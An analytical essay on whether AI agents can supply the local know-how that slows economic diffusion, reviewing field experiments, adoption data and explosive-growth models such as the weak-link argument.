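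Local knowledge is often easy to state, as with the hardness of the water at the dye works. But such a fact appears in no training data and changes over time, so an agent has to get it locally and keep it up to date. For example, the Brookings commentary describes job programmes in which the same kind of course worked in one setting and failed in another, partly because of the state of the local economy, which anyone can look up.

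When models lack local information, they guess. In the TasteVal problems without a scoring method, both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that seemed likely to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which often predicted the hidden results poorly. An agent that advised a farmer in Chad using data from farms in Kansas would be making a similar guess. It would do better to ask the farmer or read a soil sensor than to refine that guess.

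Employees also have local knowledge, such as what their colleagues will want and what the organisation tried last year. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them lead its index of general ability. A lack of local knowledge may be part of the reason, but ordinary mistakes would produce the same result, so the evidence for this is weak.

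Know-how that a team holds is harder to study because it exists in the way people work together. TASTE provides some incidental evidence of it. The researchers' preferences clearly predicted those of other researchers only when they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and felt sure of their view. Some of their judgment seems to have formed in those discussions. The models judged alone, so the study compared one model with a pair of people.

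Agents may need less of this kind of knowledge among themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, choosing the experiments and programming them. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 when a separate coding agent did the programming, a difference well within chance, and working alone cost about half as much. This fits the argument that one system can hold knowledge that used to take several specialists. The experiment didn't test how an agent would fit into a team of people. The mechanic who knows that the night shift overloads the third loom has left no transcript for an agent to learn from, and might not tell an agent that asked.

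### Teaching people or replacing them

The test of whether an agent has passed on a skill is whether people can later do the work without it, as Samuel Slater's apprentices could when they built the next mill. The best sign that people can keep what an AI tool teaches them comes from the software outages in the customer-support study. In the laboratory trial, people with AI advanced further through the steps, but nobody tested whether they could repeat the work without it.

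Agents could plausibly be good teachers. In the job programmes Brookings describes, vocational training did better when trainees got individual follow-up and courses were longer. Agents could provide the follow-up cheaply, but they could not shorten the course much.

The Inter-American Development Bank supports finishing schools, which companies and governments design together to give young people direct experience of a job. The bank reports better results when trainees do real tasks instead of simulated ones, and when assessors judge what trainees can do instead of their certificates. Because it backs these programmes, it has an interest in the result. If the bank is right, an AI agent can explain tasks and correct mistakes, but somebody still has to offer the trainee real work.

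The bank worries that such work is disappearing. In Latin America, much of the growth in formal jobs over the past two decades came from back-office support, customer service and routine analysis. Young people with weak schooling could get these jobs and learn practical judgment by doing them, but the jobs are also among the most exposed to AI. The bank also cites research by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar on the danger that people who can rely on agents will have less reason to learn what is particular to their own situation, gradually eroding the knowledge behind future decisions. The bank recommends apprenticeships, portable records of work experience and subsidies for young people's first jobs.

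In customer support, AI can teach workers or replace them. In the study, the tool made a person with two months' experience as productive as one with six, which should make beginners more attractive to hire. The workers in the Philippines learned from the AI because it could only suggest replies and they still answered the chats themselves. But a company with today's agents can let them answer many customers directly.

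## Does AI help lead to new kinds of production?

The AI tool in the Philippines helped customer support workers do a job their employer already knew how to do. To catch up, poor countries would also have to start doing work that nobody there does yet. If a tailor in Nairobi asks a chatbot how to sell phone cases and then opens a stall, the work is new to her but not to Nairobi. If she and some partners start making circuit boards for phones, the work may be new to Kenya. The complexity school's claims are about work new to a place. Its members expect places to struggle most with work unrelated to what they already do, and Pinheiro and colleagues found that countries entered such work in only about 7% of observations. Most research on AI so far covers work new to a person or a firm.

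### Advice for small businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. A randomly chosen half received an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The researchers gave the model background on Kenyan small businesses so that it would suggest borrowing from a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than approaching venture capitalists. The other half received business training guides, which only one owner later mentioned. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

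The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been performing above the median may have gained more than 15%, while those below it did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without the AI adviser. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain.

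Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned advertising or cutting prices when they described changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often chose suggestions that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or selling a new car-wash detergent.

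In customer support, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most, perhaps because the tool suggested replies for the particular customer they were helping. The AI adviser in Kenya gave each owner about two dozen suggestions, some of them bad for that business, and the owner had to choose among them. Choosing well takes knowledge of the business, so this looks like another case of absorptive capacity.

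About a fifth of the owners' questions concerned business ideas beyond what they were already doing. The surveys asked whether, in the past 30 days, the owners had considered, tested or introduced any new product, service or way of working. Otis and colleagues combined the answers into an index of innovation and found no detectable effect of the adviser. If the adviser had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found about two-thirds of the time.

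The index is a crude measure of new production, because an owner who adds a snack to the menu and one who closes the restaurant to farm fish can give the same answers. The surveys also covered only about two months after the adviser arrived, which is long enough to change prices but probably too short to learn a new trade. Stronger owners mostly described changes close to what they already did, such as an internet café renting out gaming accessories, which fits the principle of relatedness on a very small scale.

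GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model might advise a struggling owner against a price cut that GPT-4 would have suggested, and an agent with access to the accounts could check whether the cut worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that users' judgment matters when AI only gives advice than that today's systems would harm weaker businesses.

### When the AI decides

An AI system can also make the decision itself. In *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2024) registered an experiment on applications for teaching jobs in Ghana. They planned to assign applications at random to human reviewers, reviewers who saw an AI score, reviewers who saw the score and the reasons for it, or the AI alone. The employer is a non-profit that places graduates in underserved rural schools, according to VoxDev's *What role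 can (should) economists play in shaping the future of AI?* (2025).

When the AI screened applications alone, the rate of successful hires rose by 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations did no better than reviewers without them. Awuah et al. found that the reviewers who saw the recommendations systematically ignored them because they thought the AI could not tell good teachers from bad.

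Both studies used GPT-4. It produced no average gain in Kenya, where owners had to choose among its suggestions, and a large gain in Ghana, where it screened applications without anyone having to make that choice. The comparison is loose because screening applications is a single repeated decision, while running a business involves hundreds of different ones. But it fits Björkegren's suggestion that people who lack the skill to guide an AI system may do better by handing it the whole job. The Ghana result provides little direct evidence about new kinds of production, because the non-profit was already hiring teachers.

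*Mapping AI into Production* reports a third experiment, which gave some of 515 fast-growing startups information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mainly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change.

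This is a reason for optimism, because the know-how the startups lacked was easy to pass on. Stories about other firms were enough to change what the startups did. But the largest gains in revenue went to firms at or above the 90th percentile, and startups that were already growing fast presumably had many of the other capabilities they needed. Finding more uses for AI in product development could lead a firm into a new industry or just help it finish the product it was already making.

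### Trials under way in poorer countries

Researchers have registered more trials in poorer countries but have not yet reported results. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, are giving entrepreneurs in Kampala a language-model mentor to help them understand their customers and attract more. In Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers people such as food vendors and craft workers and runs until the end of December 2026. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* will measure sales, profits, employment, management and technology use.

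These trials will show whether newer models help weaker businesses more than GPT-4 did. They seem to test AI mainly as an adviser or teacher, and no finished trial in a poor country seems to have tested agents that carry out the work. The outcomes listed for Indonesia also don't include whether a firm started a different kind of business. One more survey question would cover that, but only for changes that are new to the firm.

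In *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, the charity GiveDirectly describes offering a chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda, who also received its usual payment of about $1,000. Between November 2025 and April 2026 they sent 21,000 messages, about 25 each. Some asked for business advice or help planning how to spend the money, but they quickly moved on to other subjects, including family conflicts. The messages show that very poor people will use a chatbot if offered one on an app they know, but they don't show whether people produced anything new as a result.

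### New firms in China

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and identified those where somebody had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Within each city, they compared the number of new firms in cells with and without such a patent, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI widely available.

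This method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if new registrations rise from 20 to 30 a quarter in the marked cells and from 20 to 25 in the unmarked cells, the method assumes that the marked cells would also have risen by five anyway and attributes the other five to the combination of ChatGPT and local AI skill. The actual estimate was also about five extra firms per marked cell each quarter. Across all the marked cells, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of new firms nationwide.

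Small firms accounted for all of the increase, and the number of new large firms fell. Founding teams shrank, firms had fewer shareholders, and a smaller share of founders had started another firm in the previous three years. Cai and colleagues argue that AI acted as a co-founder, giving first-time founders knowledge of their field and of how to run a business. If so, AI supplied some missing know-how, at least to individuals.

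The increase in new firms was largest in retail, business services, online platforms and other digital services, all of which could use AI in much of their work. Slightly fewer firms than before entered manufacturing and construction. Most Chinese cities already had plenty of shops and business services, so the new firms were probably doing work that already existed in their cities, though it was new to the founders. Researchers could use the same registration records to test relatedness by measuring how closely each new firm's industry matched the ones already around it.

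Several checks support the link with AI. The effect largely disappeared when Cai and colleagues marked cells by patents in other fields, so being near inventive activity in general was not enough to produce it. The effect shrank by 80% to 85% when they used a measure of earlier business activity that excluded anything linked to AI patents. Leaving out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong made little difference.

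Timing remains a concern because China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole city equally, but districts full of technology firms may have recovered differently from other districts. Registering a firm is also much easier than keeping one going, and the data end in 2024, too early to show much about which firms lasted.

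The study also can't show whether places without AI skills benefited from ChatGPT. It measures only the difference between cells, so if ChatGPT had helped founders everywhere by the same amount, the estimate would be zero. Cells with AI patents gained more than their neighbours, but a poor region with no AI patents could still have benefited.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the size of new ventures. It finds that generative AI increased entry mainly among people founding alone, while teams still had the best outcomes. Many of the new ventures required little commitment. The complexity school would expect this pattern if AI helps one person do many ordinary tasks but cannot replace a group whose members know different things. However, founders with strong ideas may also find it easier to attract partners, in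 which case the idea, not the team, would explain the success.

### Work outside one's own occupation

New combinations of skills might appear in freelance work sooner than in company registrations, because a client can ask for an unusual mix of tasks without creating a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. The study comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI turns out to broaden work.

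An earlier OpenAI report, which they cite, looked at work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific activities. In 43.5% of them, the activity belonged to an occupation other than the user's own. Examples might be a nurse drafting a budget or an accountant writing a small program. That is a large share, but there is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT, and people in small organisations have always done work outside their job titles. The messages also show what people attempted, not whether the results were good.

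The Upwork data cover what clients requested, not the work freelancers did. Chin and colleagues sorted postings into more than 400 standard tasks and looked at which ones clients requested together. Postings that involved AI had slightly more tasks on average. They also had a larger share of task pairs that clients had rarely combined before generative AI, even compared with other postings with a similar number of tasks. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI postings after the researchers adjusted for the type of work and the month.

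Part of this could come from how AI-related postings are defined. A posting counts if it asks for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Hardly anyone requested AI-generated video before 2022, so any pair that includes it would look unusual. Sorting the work into standard tasks may reduce this problem, since a posting for AI video can also count as ordinary video production. The higher budgets may only mean that clients with larger projects are more likely to mention AI. Chin and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

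"AI Agents and the Missing Know-How That Slows Economic Diffusion" also cites two studies of freelancers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in categories more exposed to generative AI. Yiu and colleagues found that more exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields and bid for more valuable contracts, but that skills specific to one field held some of them back. Freelancers may therefore be changing fields because AI has taken their old work, whether or not it helps them with the new work. Comparing freelancers who lost the same amount of work, some with good AI tools and some without, would help to separate these two effects.

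### Where people use AI

AI can help a country enter new industries only if people there use it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Average use was 28.8% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. The figures cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

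Income explains much of the pattern but not all of it. The United States came 21st, with 33.0%, behind France at nearly 50%, although Americans earn more on average. The share was over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore.

Anthropic measures each country's use of its model, Claude, relative to the country's working-age population. A score of 1 means that use is as high as the population would predict. In its September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per head had about 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person of working age.

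This correlation does not show that income itself is the cause. Richer countries tend to have better internet connections and more office work, which Anthropic offers as reasons for the pattern. Most also have more complex economies, so comparing countries can hardly separate the effect of income from that of existing specialisation.

Comparisons within the United States are more useful for this, because states differ less in their laws and infrastructure than countries do. Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical professionals used Claude more, which points to specialisation, although Claude's popularity with programmers may exaggerate the importance of computing jobs. The gaps between states were narrowing quickly, and if the trend continued they would close in two to five years. Claude use could therefore even out within one country well before it does so between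 countries.

What people use AI for also varies with income. Anthropic (2026) reports that schoolwork made up the largest share of use in the countries with the lowest income per head, while personal use was most common in rich ones. In its earlier report, Anthropic found that people in countries with low use more often handed Claude whole tasks. They might be using it to replace skills they cannot find locally, as optimists hope, or they might lack the experience to work through a task with it step by step, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

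Firms also seem to build on earlier capabilities when they adopt AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used American job advertisements to study whether remote work during the pandemic prepared firms for generative AI. Modern firms might adopt both anyway, so he focused on remote hiring driven by pressure from competitors offering remote jobs. When this pressure raised a firm's share of remote hiring by 10 percentage points, the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI later rose by 0.4 points.

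Schubert attributes this to investments that firms could reuse, such as online data systems and people who knew how to manage technical projects. If he is right, the principle of relatedness also applies to AI adoption. A firm that has never needed a database would have to build more before it could use an agent well. The effect is small in absolute terms, and job advertisements miss employees who use AI without being told to. All the firms were American, so the study does not show how much larger the obstacle is where many firms keep their records on paper.

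### Programming languages

Software is a good place to look for signs that agents weaken the principle of relatedness. Programmers need a computer and an internet connection but no port or cold storage, and agents are better at programming than at most other work. *The software complexity of nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) applies the complexity school's methods to the programming languages each country uses in open-source software.

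They found that a country's existing specialisation partly explains which programming languages it takes up and which it abandons. So relatedness matters even for software, which costs almost nothing to ship and is made with mostly free tools. This makes know-how a likelier cause of the pattern than roads or machinery. For example, programmers who work in statistics might pick up a second statistical language easily but take much longer to learn one for controlling machines. Demand could also play a part, since a country with many banks will attract work in the languages that banks use.

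Agents ought to make this distance matter less. If an agent can write the machine-control language as easily as the statistical one, a small team could take on work in a field where it has no experience. Researchers could test this by comparing how strongly relatedness predicted the adoption of new languages before and after capable coding agents arrived in 2025. Agents should have a better chance of weakening the pattern in software than in steel or medicines, because software does not depend on physical infrastructure in the same way. If they had not weakened it in software, they would be unlikely to have done so in those industries.

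Records of the programming languages each country uses can be misleading, though. If agents tend to use a few popular languages, countries will shift towards those languages. Some of this shift would look like entry into unrelated fields, even though the countries would be losing variety. A country could also write a lot of code in a new language without anyone there understanding it. A better measure would be what the software does, such as processing insurance claims or reading medical scans, because that is closer to a new kind of production than the language is.

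### A test of unrelated entry

A decisive test would measure whether access to AI makes places enter unrelated activities more often. None of these studies includes such a test, and no published study seems to have done so yet. The following design is an inference from the complexity school's methods.

First, the researcher needs a measure of relatedness. Howell, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity*, give the formula for skills, which they call density:

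$$D_{cs} = \frac{\sum_{s' \neq s} \phi_{ss'} M_{cs'}}{\sum_{s' \neq s} \phi_{ss'}}$$

Here *c* is a county and *s* is the skill it might enter. *M* is 1 if the county already specialises in another skill *s′* and 0 otherwise. φ is the proximity of the two skills, calculated as for exported products. If a skill has three neighbours with proximities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the county specialises only in the closest, its density is 0.6.

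The next step is to estimate whether AI changes the link between density and entry:

$$\text{Entry}_{cst} = \beta D_{cs,t-1} + \gamma\,(D_{cs,t-1} \times AI_{ct}) + \delta_{ct} + \theta_{st} + \varepsilon_{cst}$$

*Entry* is 1 if the county starts to specialise in the skill in year *t*, and *AI* is 1 if the county has access to AI. The terms δ and θ account for counties that were entering many skills that year and for skills that were spreading everywhere, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. β measures how much density matters without AI, and γ measures how much AI changes that effect. A negative γ would mean that density matters less with AI.

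The table shows possible results for a close activity, with a density of 0.5, and a distant one, with a density of 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of entering the close activity | Chance of entering the distant activity | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 2% | |
| AI helps only with close activities | 20% | 2% | +0.25 |
| AI doubles every chance | 20% | 4% | +0.20 |
| AI makes up for missing know-how | 12% | 6% | −0.05 |

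If AI doubles a place's chance of entering every activity, both sides could claim to be right. The place enters twice as many distant activities, which is good for its growth, but the positive γ suggests that relatedness has become more important. In proportional terms, relatedness matters as much as before, because the close activity is still five times as likely as the distant one. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which measure counts. The chance of entering distant activities is more useful than γ for forecasting catch-up growth.

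Places that adopt AI early also tend to be richer and have more varied economies, so they might start more new kinds of production even without AI. A government or donor could solve this problem by giving agents to randomly chosen towns first. Without such an experiment, researchers could use the dates when AI companies launched their services in different countries or made them work well in different languages, as long as the companies did not choose those dates because of local growth.

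Howell and colleagues have published much of the data needed for an American version. They used 433.6 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2024 to measure the skills that employers wanted in 3,194 counties. Their published data give the number of skills that each county enters and leaves in a year, but only the county's average density. A researcher would need the underlying advertisements, which require a licence, to tell related entries from unrelated ones. The published data do include coherence, a measure of how related a county's specialities are to each other, which would tend to fall if counties began to enter unrelated skills.

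Job advertisements have a more serious weakness for this purpose. An employer does not have to advertise for a skill that an agent supplies, so the data would miss new kinds of production that agents made possible. Records of what firms sell, such as exports or product registrations, would avoid this problem because they would count a new factory as new production even if agents did most of its design work.

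The test would need a lot of data because few new specialities are unrelated to a place's existing ones. If the share were 7% without AI and 10.5% with it, a study would need roughly 1,000 new specialities in places with AI and another 1,000 in places without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if outcomes in neighbouring places were correlated.

Testing whether AI agents help countries enter new industries would take time. Pinheiro and colleagues' strict definition counts an entry only if the country keeps the speciality for four more years. Data that end in 2024 can show the effect of early chatbots but not of agents that work on their own for long periods. If a country used such agents to enter a new industry in 2026, export data could confirm the entry under that definition only in about 2030. Software and company registrations could give an earlier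 answer, but they would include many ventures that will not last.

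## What this means for forecasts of explosive growth

Governments and investors want growth forecasts now, before anyone can run that test, so the economists who write them have to assume something about know-how, often without stating it. Predictions of annual growth in the 2030s range from a little above today's 2% in rich countries to 30% or more. Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become, but even those who expect very capable AI can differ several-fold on growth.

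### When output can buy workers

Davidson (2021) made the first full case for explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The report starts with two trends that point to different futures. Income per head in frontier economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Growth in world output, however, has sped up over 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise on this pattern would bring growth to 30% a year within decades. A simple curve fitted to the long record reaches infinite output in 2047, so it can't be taken as a literal forecast.

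His explanation is a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI systems that could do the work of employees and researchers would restore the loop, because a firm can spend its earnings on more of them. Economists call an input accumulable when output can buy more of it, which has always been true of machines but is not true of workers in modern economies.

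Davidson does not treat this as a prediction, and he finds long stagnation plausible too, since the number of researchers may stop growing when populations do. He reports a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though the survey did not prompt them to think about AI. He tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

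Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turned the argument into equations with estimated values. Their main model has two parts:

$$Y = A K^{\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi}\, I_A^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes the AI systems that do people's work. If *β* is 1, doubling the capital doubles output. *I* is spending on research. A larger *φ* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a smaller *λ* means that extra research spending achieves less. Growth accelerates if

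$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

Erdil and Besiroglu take *λ*/*φ* to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity, so *β* only has to be above 0.68. Suppose *β* is 1 and an economy doubles both its capital and its research spending. The capital alone doubles output. The research eventually raises technology by about 25%, so output ends up about 2.5 times as high. The economy can then more than double its investment, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

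A second version of the model leaves out new technology altogether, so that growth comes only from building more machines and more AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where *c̄* is the cost of an AI system that does as much as one worker and *s* is the share of income that the economy saves. At a saving rate of 20% the limit is about $15,000, and at 30% it is about $27,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

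They also allow for one kind of slow diffusion, in which spending on AI workers takes a few years to add to the workforce, and report that it reduces growth only slightly. The reduction may be larger near the threshold. In a simplified version of the model, which is not in their paper, if money takes two years on average to become a working machine or AI system, growth that would have been 30% falls to about 21%. That would still be about seven times the recent rate of world growth.

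The larger gap in Erdil and Besiroglu's model is that it allows for capabilities that arrive late but not for ones that never arrive. An AI worker in the model is as productive from its first day as an average American worker, who has reliable power, suppliers, courts and experienced colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu do list land, energy and the speed of automation among their uncertainties, and they put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

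### How much automation is enough

Later work has mostly asked how many tasks AI has to take over, and which ones. In Epoch AI's simulations for *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI did only 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passed 30% when AI did roughly 50% to 70%. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated full automation within 20 years. According to Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), growth in that simulation rose to about 18% a year while wages fell by about 85%.

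Economists disagree about whether explosive growth would require AI to automate the production of goods or only research. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a literature review that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines, but that automating research alone might not.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, give a formula that makes the question easier to see:

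$$0.5 f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 f_h > 1$$

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI performs in one activity: general research (*A*), the production of goods and services (*Y*), research on AI software (*S*) or research on computer hardware (*h*). Growth explodes if the weighted total is above 1. Hardware research has by far the largest weight, because the researchers assume that ideas for better chips get harder to find much more slowly than other ideas do. They base this on the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which may not continue.

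Automating all software research and nothing else brings the total to exactly 1, which is the threshold. Adding 5% automation in the other three activities raises it to about 1.3. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this combination and finds a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model heads for infinity by a definite date. The 2025 formula lets AI's work substitute for people's work fairly easily, so no single task can hold everything back. The 2026 paper also considers bottlenecks and concludes that the result still holds if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

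### The weak-link reply

Aghion, Jones and Jones give the main counterargument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, become a small part of the economy as spending shifts to whatever is slow to improve. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

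In their model output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is below 1, so having plenty of one task makes up only partly for a shortage of another. To see the limit this sets, suppose that every task starts at one unit. Output is then

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where *X* is the amount of each task. Because *ρ* is negative, the term for a task shrinks towards zero as the amount of it grows. If AI supplies a share *s* of the tasks without limit and nothing else changes, only the remaining 1 − *s* contribute to the sum, and output rises by a factor of

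$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.78 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind the model, has used numbers like those in the first column. In one of his examples, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%, according to the blog Conversable Economist.

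The table also shows that the effect of automation depends heavily on *σ*. At 0.2, even near-complete automation would do little, while at 0.8 the limit is too high to matter. The evidence does not settle the value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. That figure traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

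The formula also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If the people whose tasks AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks, the limits at a *σ* of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4 with half of the tasks automated, and from 10 to 100 with nine tenths automated. The higher figures assume that these people can acquire the know-how for their new work, so that an accountant, for example, can become as good an electrician as the existing ones. If that takes years, the economy will be nearer the lower figures in the meantime.

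Both sets of figures limit how much richer an economy can get from a given share of automated tasks, not how fast it can grow, and that limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can be steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At a *σ* of 0.5, growth in their model settles at about twice that fraction. Taking over 1% of the remaining tasks a year therefore gives about 2% growth, roughly the historical US rate. Growth of 30% would require taking over about 12% a year. At that pace, an economy that had automated half of its tasks would reach 99% after about 30 years.

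Epoch AI's simulations look less at odds with the weak-link argument because much of the dispute is about speed. With 30% of tasks in unlimited supply, a *σ* of 0.5 and workers who can move freely, output could double. Growth would be about 19% a year if that took four years, but less than 4% if it took 20.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) looks for the same pattern in the American economy. It estimates that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the old ones, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they describe as heroic.

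They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases, automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

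Hidalgo and Stojkoski's capability model also has a ceiling, but for a different reason, which holds whatever the value of *σ*. Each factor in their formula is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so raising a capability from 0.3 to 1 multiplies output by 3.3, and better agents add nothing after that. The formula therefore measures how close a country is to the best possible output, *A*, but not how fast *A* rises.

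Explosive growth at the frontier would be growth in *A*. If *A* rose by 30% a year and nothing else changed, a country producing 35% of the maximum would also grow by 30% a year. But newer methods may need more capabilities. A country with a 90% chance of having each capability produces 35% of the maximum when a product needs ten capabilities and 12% when it needs twenty, so it could fall much further behind without losing any skills. This link between the two models is an inference. It holds only if frontier methods become more demanding, which agents might prevent by doing the extra work themselves.

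### Where missing know-how would matter

A lack of know-how in AI research, in building physical things at the frontier, or in spreading new methods to other countries could hold back explosive growth. These obstacles would not all have the same effect.

AI research looks the least vulnerable to slow diffusion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* sets out the simplest account of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Nothing in this loop has to cross a border or wait for a port, and developers can test many results within hours. The judgment that models lack may still slow it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. The TasteVal results show that models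 already choose experiments well, but they struggle to judge which proposals researchers would prefer.

A gap like that would not necessarily stop the loop. If agents did 99% of research tasks without limit and people did the remaining 1%, research output could still rise a hundredfold at a *σ* of 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. At a *σ* of 0.2, output could only triple. How much missing judgment would hold back AI research therefore depends on *σ*, which nobody has measured for research.

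Physical work is a more serious limit. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks hold back research even when AI does the thinking. In their model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They consider this a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

Building chips, power stations and robots also involves know-how that nobody has written down and that takes money and materials to test. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could double in number in about a year, assuming AI direction can supply this know-how to whole factories. Trammell and Korinek's case for rapid growth depends on machines that can make more machines. Those machines would have to handle mining, smelting, machining, assembly and repair, and any step that still took an experienced person would limit the rest.

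The spread of new methods to other countries may matter least for growth at the frontier. Suppose frontier economies, including China, produce 60% of world output and grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. World output then grows by 19% in the first year, 25% after five years and 28% after ten, because the frontier makes up a growing share of the total. World growth would end up close to the explosive threshold even if no new industries reached poor countries.

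Frontier economies depend on other countries for some inputs, such as the copper and other minerals needed for robots and power lines. In some places, a new mine can't open until it has a road, a power supply and people who know how to run it. If those mines opened slowly, a lack of know-how in poorer countries could slow growth at the frontier too. Otherwise, the complexity school's argument is much more useful for predicting which countries will share in growth than whether that growth will be explosive.

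### The price of being late

Today a country 20 years behind the frontier can still be fairly rich. In the table, each country follows the frontier's path exactly, a fixed number of years later.

| Growth at the frontier | 5 years behind | 10 years behind | 20 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 91% of frontier income | 82% | 67% |
| 4.5% a year | 80% | 64% | 41% |
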